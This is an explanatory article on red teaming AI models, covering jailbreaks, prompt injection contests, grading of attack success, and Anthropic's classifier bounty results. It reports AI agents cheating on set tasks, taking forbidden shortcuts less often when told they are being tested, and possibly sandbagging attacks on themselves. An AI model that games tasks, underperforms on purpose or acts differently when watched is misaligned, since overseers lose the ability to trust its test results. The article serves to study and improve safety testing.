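# Red Teaming of AI Models: What It Finds, Whether It Makes Released Models Safer, and Why Developers Invest in It

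## What red teaming is and what it would mean for it to work

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, with its developer's knowledge or for the public benefit, to find harmful behaviour so that someone can fix it or take it into account. The targets are mostly large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and agents, which use these models to run code or operate other software for a user. Attackers look for behaviour ranging from insults and leaked phone numbers to help with building weapons. Large developers red-team their models before release, often with outside help, and governments now act on the results. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts how a reported flaw led the US government to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

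Red teaming clearly finds flaws in models. It is much harder to establish whether it makes released models safer, partly because "safer" is hard to define.

### From war games to chatbots

The name comes from military exercises. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the formal term "red team" to the US military of the 1960s, when red stood for the Soviet Union. The red side had to think like the opponent and expose weaknesses in a plan.

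Computer security borrowed the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems. The field later added bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, argued for bringing both to AI. AI red teams already existed, mostly inside large industry and government laboratories. The article's only example of a company bounty was Twitter's offer in July 2021 to pay for evidence of bias in its image-cropping algorithm.

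Two papers from 2022 set the pattern for red teaming language models. In one of them, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to write questions for a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind, and another program to mark which replies were offensive. Half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The team then trained the questioning model to provoke as many offensive replies as it could. The rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The model had learned to exploit one weakness repeatedly. Later studies often report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a grader counts as having produced harmful output. This early result is a reason to read that figure with care, because it can rise while the variety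 of flaws found falls.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, instead paid 324 crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's models in open-ended conversation, and collected 38,961 attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the answers people prefer, became harder to attack as they grew larger, while plain models of the same sizes did not. The collection included no attacks on the models' ability to write code. It also lacked some types of attack that the researchers knew from informal testing could succeed, such as having the model play a malevolent character.

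The term has since come to cover almost any test with hostile inputs, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated versions are hard to distinguish from benchmarks, the standard tests given in the same form to every model. But unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to the particular system it is testing, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts as its key advantage. Majumdar and colleagues argue that the practice has become too narrow, because military red teams originally questioned whole plans and their assumptions, while AI red teams mostly probe a model that already exists.

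### Safeguards and ways around them

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they monitor accounts for signs of abuse. They also add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous.

Suppose a bakery runs a chatbot and instructs it never to give away the recipe for the house cake. When a customer asks for the recipe directly, the chatbot refuses. The customer then asks for a short play in which a retiring baker dictates the recipe to her apprentice, and the chatbot writes it, recipe included. That is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If the same trick also reveals the supplier prices, the staff rota and anything else the bakery wanted to keep secret, it is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of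 harmful requests. The bakery might respond by adding a classifier that blocks any reply mentioning flour and eggs. This would stop the leak, but it would also block replies to customers asking about egg allergies. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive.

Testers differ on how widely a jailbreak must work to count as universal, so a count of universal jailbreaks means little without the threshold. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts had produced no universal jailbreak against its defences, though a CNAS brief points out that testers still found non-universal ones. The brief also treats every model as breakable in principle, because training only approximates the line between what to answer and what to refuse. On that view, the interesting quantity is the cost to jailbreak, an estimate of what an attacker would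 spend to find a universal jailbreak with a given method.

### One cycle of testing

A round of red teaming starts with the team deciding which harms to look for and what kind of attacker to imagine, such as a bored teenager or a funded group with months to spend. Security specialists call this the threat model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* adds other questions to settle in advance, such as which system is being tested, at what stage of its life cycle, and what would count as success. On the last question, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, written for the testing contractor Scale AI, recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts, because the same code can protect a network or break into one. They score the request separately from the answer, and they also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

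People, programs or both then carry out the attack. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes an automated form in which one model attacks a target model and a judge model grades the replies, which is essentially the 2022 DeepMind arrangement.

Grading is less reliable than the resulting percentages make it seem. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the crowdworkers' conversations for whether the attack had succeeded. When ratings used a five-point scale, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker's own rating raised it to 0.55. The team was also unsure whether crowdworkers had the expertise to judge an answer about explosives or drugs. An automated judge can grade more conversations,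 but Perez and colleagues warn that a flawed one can miss entire kinds of failure.

Developers can fix the problems that red teaming finds in several ways. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in the training data, which a developer could delete before training the next version. Ganguli and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two replies at every turn, then used those choices to train a model to score replies for harm. One version of the chatbot drafted sixteen replies and showed only the two that scored as least harmful. This version was the hardest to attack, though the researchers noticed that it tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

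After the repair, the team attacks again. *ARES* (2026) reports a good result from a second round, using an automated system that finds and repairs flaws. The rate at which attacks uncovered vulnerabilities fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The paper argues that trying to eliminate the rest would typically make the model refuse too much. A fall that large is strong evidence that the model resists the kinds of attack the system generates, but weaker evidence that it would resist a new kind of attack from an outsider.

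Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back, and usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. Everything up to that decision is pre-deployment testing, whether the developer or outsiders do it. This work can start before the product is finished. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate precautions for research, for use by the company's own staff and for public release. Majumdar and colleagues regard red teaming as only a performance unless someone tracks the findings, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new problems.

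### What the testers test, and who they are

Red teams may be after any of three quite different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

- Dangerous capabilities are what a model could do for an attacker if nothing held it back. The relevant measure is uplift, how far a model's help takes a user beyond what other available tools already allow.
- Safeguards against misuse are what stands between that capability and the attacker. Most work on jailbreaks belongs here.
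- An agent's own misbehaviour needs no attacker. An agent with an ordinary job may cheat on the task or ignore a restriction.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a testing company, reports different kinds of failure separately. In November 2026, it listed a 5.7% chance that a single attempt would break the chemical weapons safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. It also reported that the same model cheated in 8.0% of runs when working as an agent on set tasks. The two figures measure different failures, so their average would not be useful.

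Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, so the model's capability matters most. Even with safeguards in place, open-weight and closed models can differ greatly. When Oathout and colleagues ran 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model produced a violation 44% of the time, compared with less than 16% for every closed frontier model.

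Testers differ mainly in access and independence. In-house teams have the most access: they can query the model without limit, inspect its training data and internals, and get flaws fixed before outsiders encounter them. But they work for the company whose product they attack, and Avin and colleagues observe that experts may lack incentives to address harms from their own organisations. Contractors bring labour and specialist knowledge, but they do not always define red teaming the same way. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described it as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while another participant compared red teams to security guards who stop harmful information getting out.

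Government testers include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which work with developers to test models before release. Members of the public take part through bug bounties and open competitions, and Gray Swan reuses attacks from its competitions in later tests. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings university researchers and regional experts into the company's testing. Outsiders generally see less of the system, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they contribute insights of their own.

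### Three meanings of "effective"

Someone who calls red teaming effective may mean that it finds real flaws, that developers fix them and the fixes last, or that fewer people come to harm after release. A programme can find real flaws without achieving either of the other two.

It is easiest to show that red teaming finds flaws, since anyone with access to the model can reproduce a harmful answer. People then disagree about whether the flaw matters and what risks nobody looked for. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) concludes that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have caused public controversy.

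Showing that a repair will last takes more evidence than one successful retest. The original attacks must fail, and so must new ones from people who know what the developer changed. The model must still answer harmless requests. The repair must also hold in the next version of the model, because further training may undo it.

A fall in actual harm is even harder to show, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the testing, which nobody observes. Attackers rarely report their attempts, and someone who is refused by one model can turn to another, perhaps an open-weight one. Much of the damage would also be an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the firm, so company records are a poor place to look for it. Meanwhile, developers are rewarded for seeming safe, and testing can help them seem safe even when it does not work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical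 problem* (2024) describes red teaming as a kind of reassurance for the public, governments and investors.

### Why a clean test does not prove safety

If a team sends a model *n* independent prompts, each with the same probability *p* of drawing a harmful answer, the chance that none of the answers is harmful is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this formula to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 hostile prompts.

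| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts find none | Prompts needed to push that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | about 300,000 |

A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. If all 520 answers are harmless, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the harm rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, because at that rate a test of this size would still come back clean 5% of the time. A million similar requests could still produce some 5,700 harmful answers. Real test sets provide weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because many prompts are paraphrases of one another. With 25 variants in each family and even a modest correlation between them, 520 prompts provide about as much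 information as 150 independent ones.

Skilled attackers can avoid some of this arithmetic. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, its failure divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to match that at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would instead break 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. To find out which kind of campaign they have, testers must try it on models whose weaknesses they already know, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report the result. In this calculation, a hundred linked attempts by one expert count as a single trial.

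All of this assumes that the test resembles real use. A limit on harm under one set of prompts does not imply any limit under another, and Kaur found that two leading sets of hostile prompts do not much resemble ordinary chatbot traffic. They may be more like real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Perez and colleagues also pointed out in 2022 that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so the defender has to stop every attempt.

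The model itself may behave differently when it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* uses that term for a system's ability to detect that it is being tested, and "sandbagging" for deliberate underperformance on capability tests. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's agent safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the scores substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

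A small experiment on a newer model suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) added one line to a task, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single, deliberately obvious trap, so the size of the effect in other settings is unknown.

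## Controlled studies of how the test shapes what is found

A red-teaming result depends on the test as well as the model. Researchers can measure this by keeping the model fixed and changing one part of the test, such as the attackers' instructions, the rule for grading answers or the attackers themselves. Such studies indicate how much a published attack success rate might have differed if the developer had run the test another way, but they cannot establish whether a model is safe.

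### Instructions to the attackers

Organisers of red-teaming exercises give their attackers very different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than five hundred words. Some included complete worked attacks, while others did not define what counted as a harmful answer.

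To see whether this matters, the team took the instructions from five real exercises, by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and AISI. The team then had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the category, the middle one specified loss of life, and the most detailed one added instructions for making a particular poison.

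A small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set for each of five open-weight target models, and a standard automated procedure refined them. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 yielded a usable result. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the targets' answers out of ten, and six or more counted as a successful attack.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in some detail / in full detail | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
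| Short / medium / long text | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with a definition of the harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

Examples made the largest difference. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal.

More detailed instructions succeeded less often for autonomy and physical harm, but for psychological harm the success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7% as detail increased. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, while the two more specific versions succeeded only about 5% of the time. Two teams using different levels of detail could therefore report very different rates for the same model and both be right. The difference partly reflects what was requested as well as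 how it was worded, because developers guard more heavily against a request for a named poison than against one for anything physically harmful.

The choice of harm affected an attack's odds of success almost as much as the choice of target model. A typical change of harm shifted the odds by a factor of 1.24, and a typical change of target shifted them by 1.31. Both effects are modest, and the full statistical model, which included the instructions, the harm and the target, explained only about 10% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded.

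The evidence about harm and detail is stronger than the rest because the researchers varied those two properties deliberately. Examples and definitions came with the original texts, so those rows of the table compare documents from five organisations, which differ in many other ways. The researchers also sorted the texts by length only after the rewriting. They found the same main patterns when they used a proprietary frontier model as the attacker, and again when they used it as the target. No people took part, although all five original texts were written for people, so it is unknown how far human testers would respond in the same way.

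Feffer and colleagues want developers to publish, or at least describe, the instructions they give attackers, because a test cannot rule out harms that nobody asked the attackers to look for. Kaur proposes a longer list of disclosures for any clean result, including how the testers tried to draw out harmful behaviour, whether they counted prompts or whole campaigns, and the smallest failure rate they set out to detect. The laboratory running the test already has all of this information.

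### What counts as a successful attack

After the attacks, someone still has to decide which ones worked. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the grading model.

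The researchers then used two attacks to run the 520 AdvBench prompts against small versions of Meta's open-weight models Llama 2 and Llama 3, producing 2,080 answers. One attack searches automatically for wording that gets past a refusal. The first author used a written rule to label all 1,040 answers from that attack by hand, and counted 48 successes. Eight automated graders also assessed these answers.

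| Grader | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Missed, of the 48 | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 classifier | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
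| GPT-4o, scale of 0 to 10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

For Llama 3, the reported rate ranges from 1.9% to 7.7% with no change in the model or its answers. Moving a cutoff can have a similar effect. With the GPT-4o judge and the five-point scale, the overall rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3% when only a 5 counted, as in some published work.

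An overall success rate can also look plausible when many of the individual judgments are wrong. With its cutoff at 3, the same judge counted as many successes as the human annotator, but the annotator considered a third of the answers it counted harmless. A developer using the judge's list to repair individual failures would work on those 16 harmless answers and miss 16 others that needed attention.

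The choice of grader could reverse a comparison between models. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were about equally vulnerable according to the human labels. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look significantly more vulnerable. Most of the extra Llama 3 responses it counted as successful attacks were refusals, mainly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation scores the answer without the request, and the refusals mentioned bombs.

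Other disagreements were about what counts as harmful. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence, while two others treated it as parody. Under the human annotator's rules, fake news had to be plausible enough to cause harm, but an answer about weapons could count as harmful even if its steps would not work. Another annotator could reasonably have chosen different rules, so the "missed" column records disagreements with one person rather than proven errors.

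Large differences remained when the grader changed. The second attack disables refusal inside the model, which requires access to its parameters. Its success rate ranged from 66% to 97% depending on the grader, but every grader scored it far above the first attack. A gap of 60 percentage points between two attacks is therefore probably real, while a gap of three points between two models may reflect only the choice of grader. This supports the argument in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates count as measurements only under certain conditions.

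Testers can avoid some of these problems by scoring an outcome that a computer can check. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, had AI agents bargain over 100 units of value, with each side bearing a cost of 30. An ordinary opponent made a profit of about 20, roughly an even split. After an automated search for more profitable tactics, the opponent made between 39 and 65, depending on the target. When the opponent made 65, the target lost 25 units on a deal it could have refused without a loss. Profit measured the opponent's success, so nobody had to judge whether its messages were manipulative. But this approach only works when the outcome has an agreed value, so it can't be used to score a dangerous answer about chemistry.

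### People against machines

Studies that compare human and automated attackers disagree about which is better, partly because they count differently. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 29 prompt injection scenarios, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. An automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, with up to 800 queries for each. In a competition with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each scenario.

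That comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario while the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% of the scenarios, and the search beat the other two. It seems fair to conclude that a large crowd beat one run of the search, and that the search was roughly as good as a committed individual.

A more recent comparison points the other way. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, also called GPT-Red, that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The researchers took scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. The model succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human red-teamers in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work (*GPT-Red*, 2026).

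The two results are compatible because Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates, whereas Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. In an open competition, beginners pull the average down without affecting the best result. Success also depends on the opportunity to practise. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote an attack without querying the target, and much better when it could try attacks and revise them. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red missed, but their experiment could not test this because it fixed the scenarios in advance.

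The largest data set comes from Crucible, a public training site where users try to extract secrets from chatbots or otherwise defeat their defences. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

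Users chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled experiment, and people who can write an attack program may be better attackers. The researchers also had to infer who was using automation. They initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used classifiers and language models for the less obvious cases. The difference in average attempts, 472.5 in automated sessions and 8.0 in manual ones, is therefore partly a product of the labelling. Users' choice of method also affects the speed comparison. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6, but few people would write a program for a puzzle they could solve in two minutes.

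*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) reports that its machine-written prompts succeeded against GPT-4o about 80% of the time, while "human red teaming" stayed below 4%. But the human side consisted of published question sets, which developers may already have used in training, and no person was adapting to the model's answers. The researchers had also filtered their own prompts for those most likely to break six smaller models. The result is good evidence that old question sets are too easy, but we can learn little from it about what live testers can do.

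### Cost and variety

Human attackers must be paid every time, while automated ones can be expensive to build and cheap to reuse. The competition that Nasr and colleagues ran paid $14,600 to the top seven participants, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety training run of its kind. Once built, GPT-Red can produce enough attacks for use in training, which people cannot. The cost of a jailbreak by people and by machines can't be compared directly from these studies, because some report queries or minutes and others report prize money or computation.

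Automated red teaming has long been weak at producing varied attacks. In its earlier *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, OpenAI observed that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or invented new ones that did not work. Nasr and colleagues likewise noticed no completely new strategy in the output of their search. Diao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the common practice of rewriting a starting list of harmful requests, which leaves the results close in meaning to the originals.

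Training can make this worse. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as the DeepMind model had with "invisible" in 2022. Adding defenders with different strengths encouraged the attacker to find each one's particular weakness. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new kind of attack, in which planted text passes for the target's own reasoning. Another research group found it independently at about the same time. Automated attackers can evidently find new kinds of attack, at least within the scenarios people give them.

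An AI attacker that succeeds more often can be less varied in its methods. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 attempts by AI models to break into the same ordinary computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in only 56%, but took 98 different paths in 100 runs. A developer would want Gemini Flash-Lite for checking whether a known hole is still open, but would probably learn more from GPT-4o-mini when looking for unknown holes.

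### Combining attackers

Most researchers recommend using people and machines together, but there is little direct evidence for this. On Crucible, users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, compared with 76.9% for purely automated work. This does not show that combining methods hurts, because many of these users may have turned to automation only after failing by hand, which would mean their challenges were harder.

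*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison by testing one automated system with different libraries of attack methods. The system succeeded 75% of the time with methods devised by people and 78% with methods it proposed itself. With both, it succeeded 82% of the time according to the paper's table, or 86% according to its text. The gain is real but small, and it came from combining written methods, without people working alongside the system.

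A developer might also have a model help attack itself. Many automated attackers work in a loop in which a model diagnoses why the last attempt failed and then writes a new one. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested which model should do each job. Their targets were agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, working in simulated settings such as telecoms and customer records. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated system reached the forbidden state.

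| Who diagnoses the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy of the model | Separate copy | 57.3% |
| The target itself | Separate copy | 63.2% |
| The target itself | The target itself | 46.2% |

The target can give a better diagnosis because its session still contains its inputs and reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the success rate of later attacks fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. But the target was much worse at writing attacks on itself. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8% when it wrote them.

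Refusals do not explain the whole drop. One GPT-5.1 agent refused in only 3.6% of tasks, yet its success rate on direct requests for misuse fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues call this consistent with sandbagging but stress that they cannot observe a motive. Whatever the cause, a developer who relies on a model to attack itself could mistake the model's reluctance or weak attacks for robustness.

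### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Researchers can use two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws neither team found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where scientists use it to estimate animal populations they cannot count in full.

Suppose Team A finds 20 flaws in a model and Team B finds 15, with 5 flaws on both lists. Team B has found 5 of Team A's 20, or a quarter. If Team B also finds a quarter of all the flaws that exist, then its 15 must be a quarter of the total:

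20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so an estimated 30 are still unseen.

The calculation assumes that the teams' findings are independent, meaning that Team B is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not Team A found it. This is usually doubtful in red teaming, because some flaws are easy to find and both teams find them. The overlap then makes the teams look more thorough than they are, so the estimate is too low.

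A model might have 10 easy flaws, which every team finds, and 100 hard ones, each of which a team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, two teams would find 20 flaws each, with 11 on both lists. The formula gives a total of 20 × 20 / 11, or about 36. The teams have found 29 different flaws, so they would conclude that about 7 are left, when the true number is 81.

The estimate can also be too high. If Team A concentrates on fraud and Team B on weapons, they will have few findings in common even if each has covered its own area thoroughly. Researchers can also misjudge whether two findings are the same flaw, since two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit one weakness. In the original example, counting 4 shared flaws instead of 5 raises the estimate of unseen flaws from 30 to 44, and counting 6 lowers it to 21.

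Theodoro (2026) notes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that researchers have already used the method to estimate how complete a security audit of a language model was. Theodoro used a version of it to estimate how many actions of AI agents were missing from logs. When the simulated logs lost records independently, the method's 95% intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time. In one test, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the remaining record could not show. The intervals then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time but were barely wider, so nothing in the output revealed the problem.

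Red teams have no true count of flaws to check an estimate against. They can make independence between two teams more plausible by using attackers with different skills and methods and by not sharing findings until both have finished. Two automated attackers built on the same model, or two human teams with the same instructions, are likely to share blind spots. If neither team looks for a certain kind of harm, the estimate leaves out every flaw of that kind.

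## Experiments that attack a model, repair it and attack it again

The most direct way to find out whether red teaming makes a model safer is to attack the model, repair what broke and attack it again. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of doing this with several generations of the safety classifiers that guard its Claude models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

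### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The "constitution" is a written list of rules for which content to allow or block. A language model uses the rules to generate large numbers of example requests and answers, then translates, rewords or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developer trains the classifiers on these examples and on a set of harmless ones. To respond to a new threat, the developer changes the rules and generates new examples.

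Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got all ten answered. An answer counted if an automated grader found at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours and filed 113 reports. None of the jailbreaks they reported got all ten questions answered, although nine got more than six answered. When an answer had to contain as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no jailbreak got more than five answered. Anthropic paid the participants $95,000 in total.

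The classifiers contributed much more to this result than the model's refusal training. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different versions of the system. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the request classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

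But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have released it. In many of their best results, the attackers exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by drawing out an answer until its length earned points. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let the system keep sending text after a classifier had flagged it.

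The team then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers, more examples of harmless content and new thresholds for blocking. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate. The increase in refusals, 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

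In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak a model protected by its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's announcement of the work, reports that nobody cleared all eight levels of the challenge in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The 339 people who cleared at least one level spent about 3,700 hours in total, comparable to the effort that failed against the prototype.

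The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas during a real attack it could investigate suspicious accounts and retrain the classifiers. But a real attacker would not have to stop after seven days.

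### What broke and what Anthropic changed

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presented a successor to the original design and reported two weaknesses in the original. Attackers could get a harmful request past the request classifier by scattering it across harmless-looking text. They could also have the model disguise its answer to get it past the answer classifier, which checked answers without the question. Two attacks of this general type cut a Claude model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The team expected attackers to find disguises that reduced accuracy less.

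The main repair was a single "exchange classifier" that read the answer together with the question. This made disguises easier to spot but increased the computation by half. To reduce it, the team had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. The probe is a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, which the model produces anyway, so it adds almost no computation.

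Anthropic tested each design with a bounty that had eight questions and top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. The team counted a jailbreak as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
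|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version is cheaper, adding only about 1% to the cost of running a model.

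The gain in robustness is less certain because the final version faced the fewest attempts. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts against the original design would have produced about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with roughly a one in three chance of producing none. If the final version were no better than the two-stage one, testers would still have found at most one high-risk flaw about half the time.

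The evidence for reading the question and answer together is better. The three designs that do so had 8 high-risk flaws in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the design that does not. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats every attempt as independent, when many came from the same person refining one idea. Partway through the series, Anthropic also changed the prizes, half the questions and the help it gave participants.

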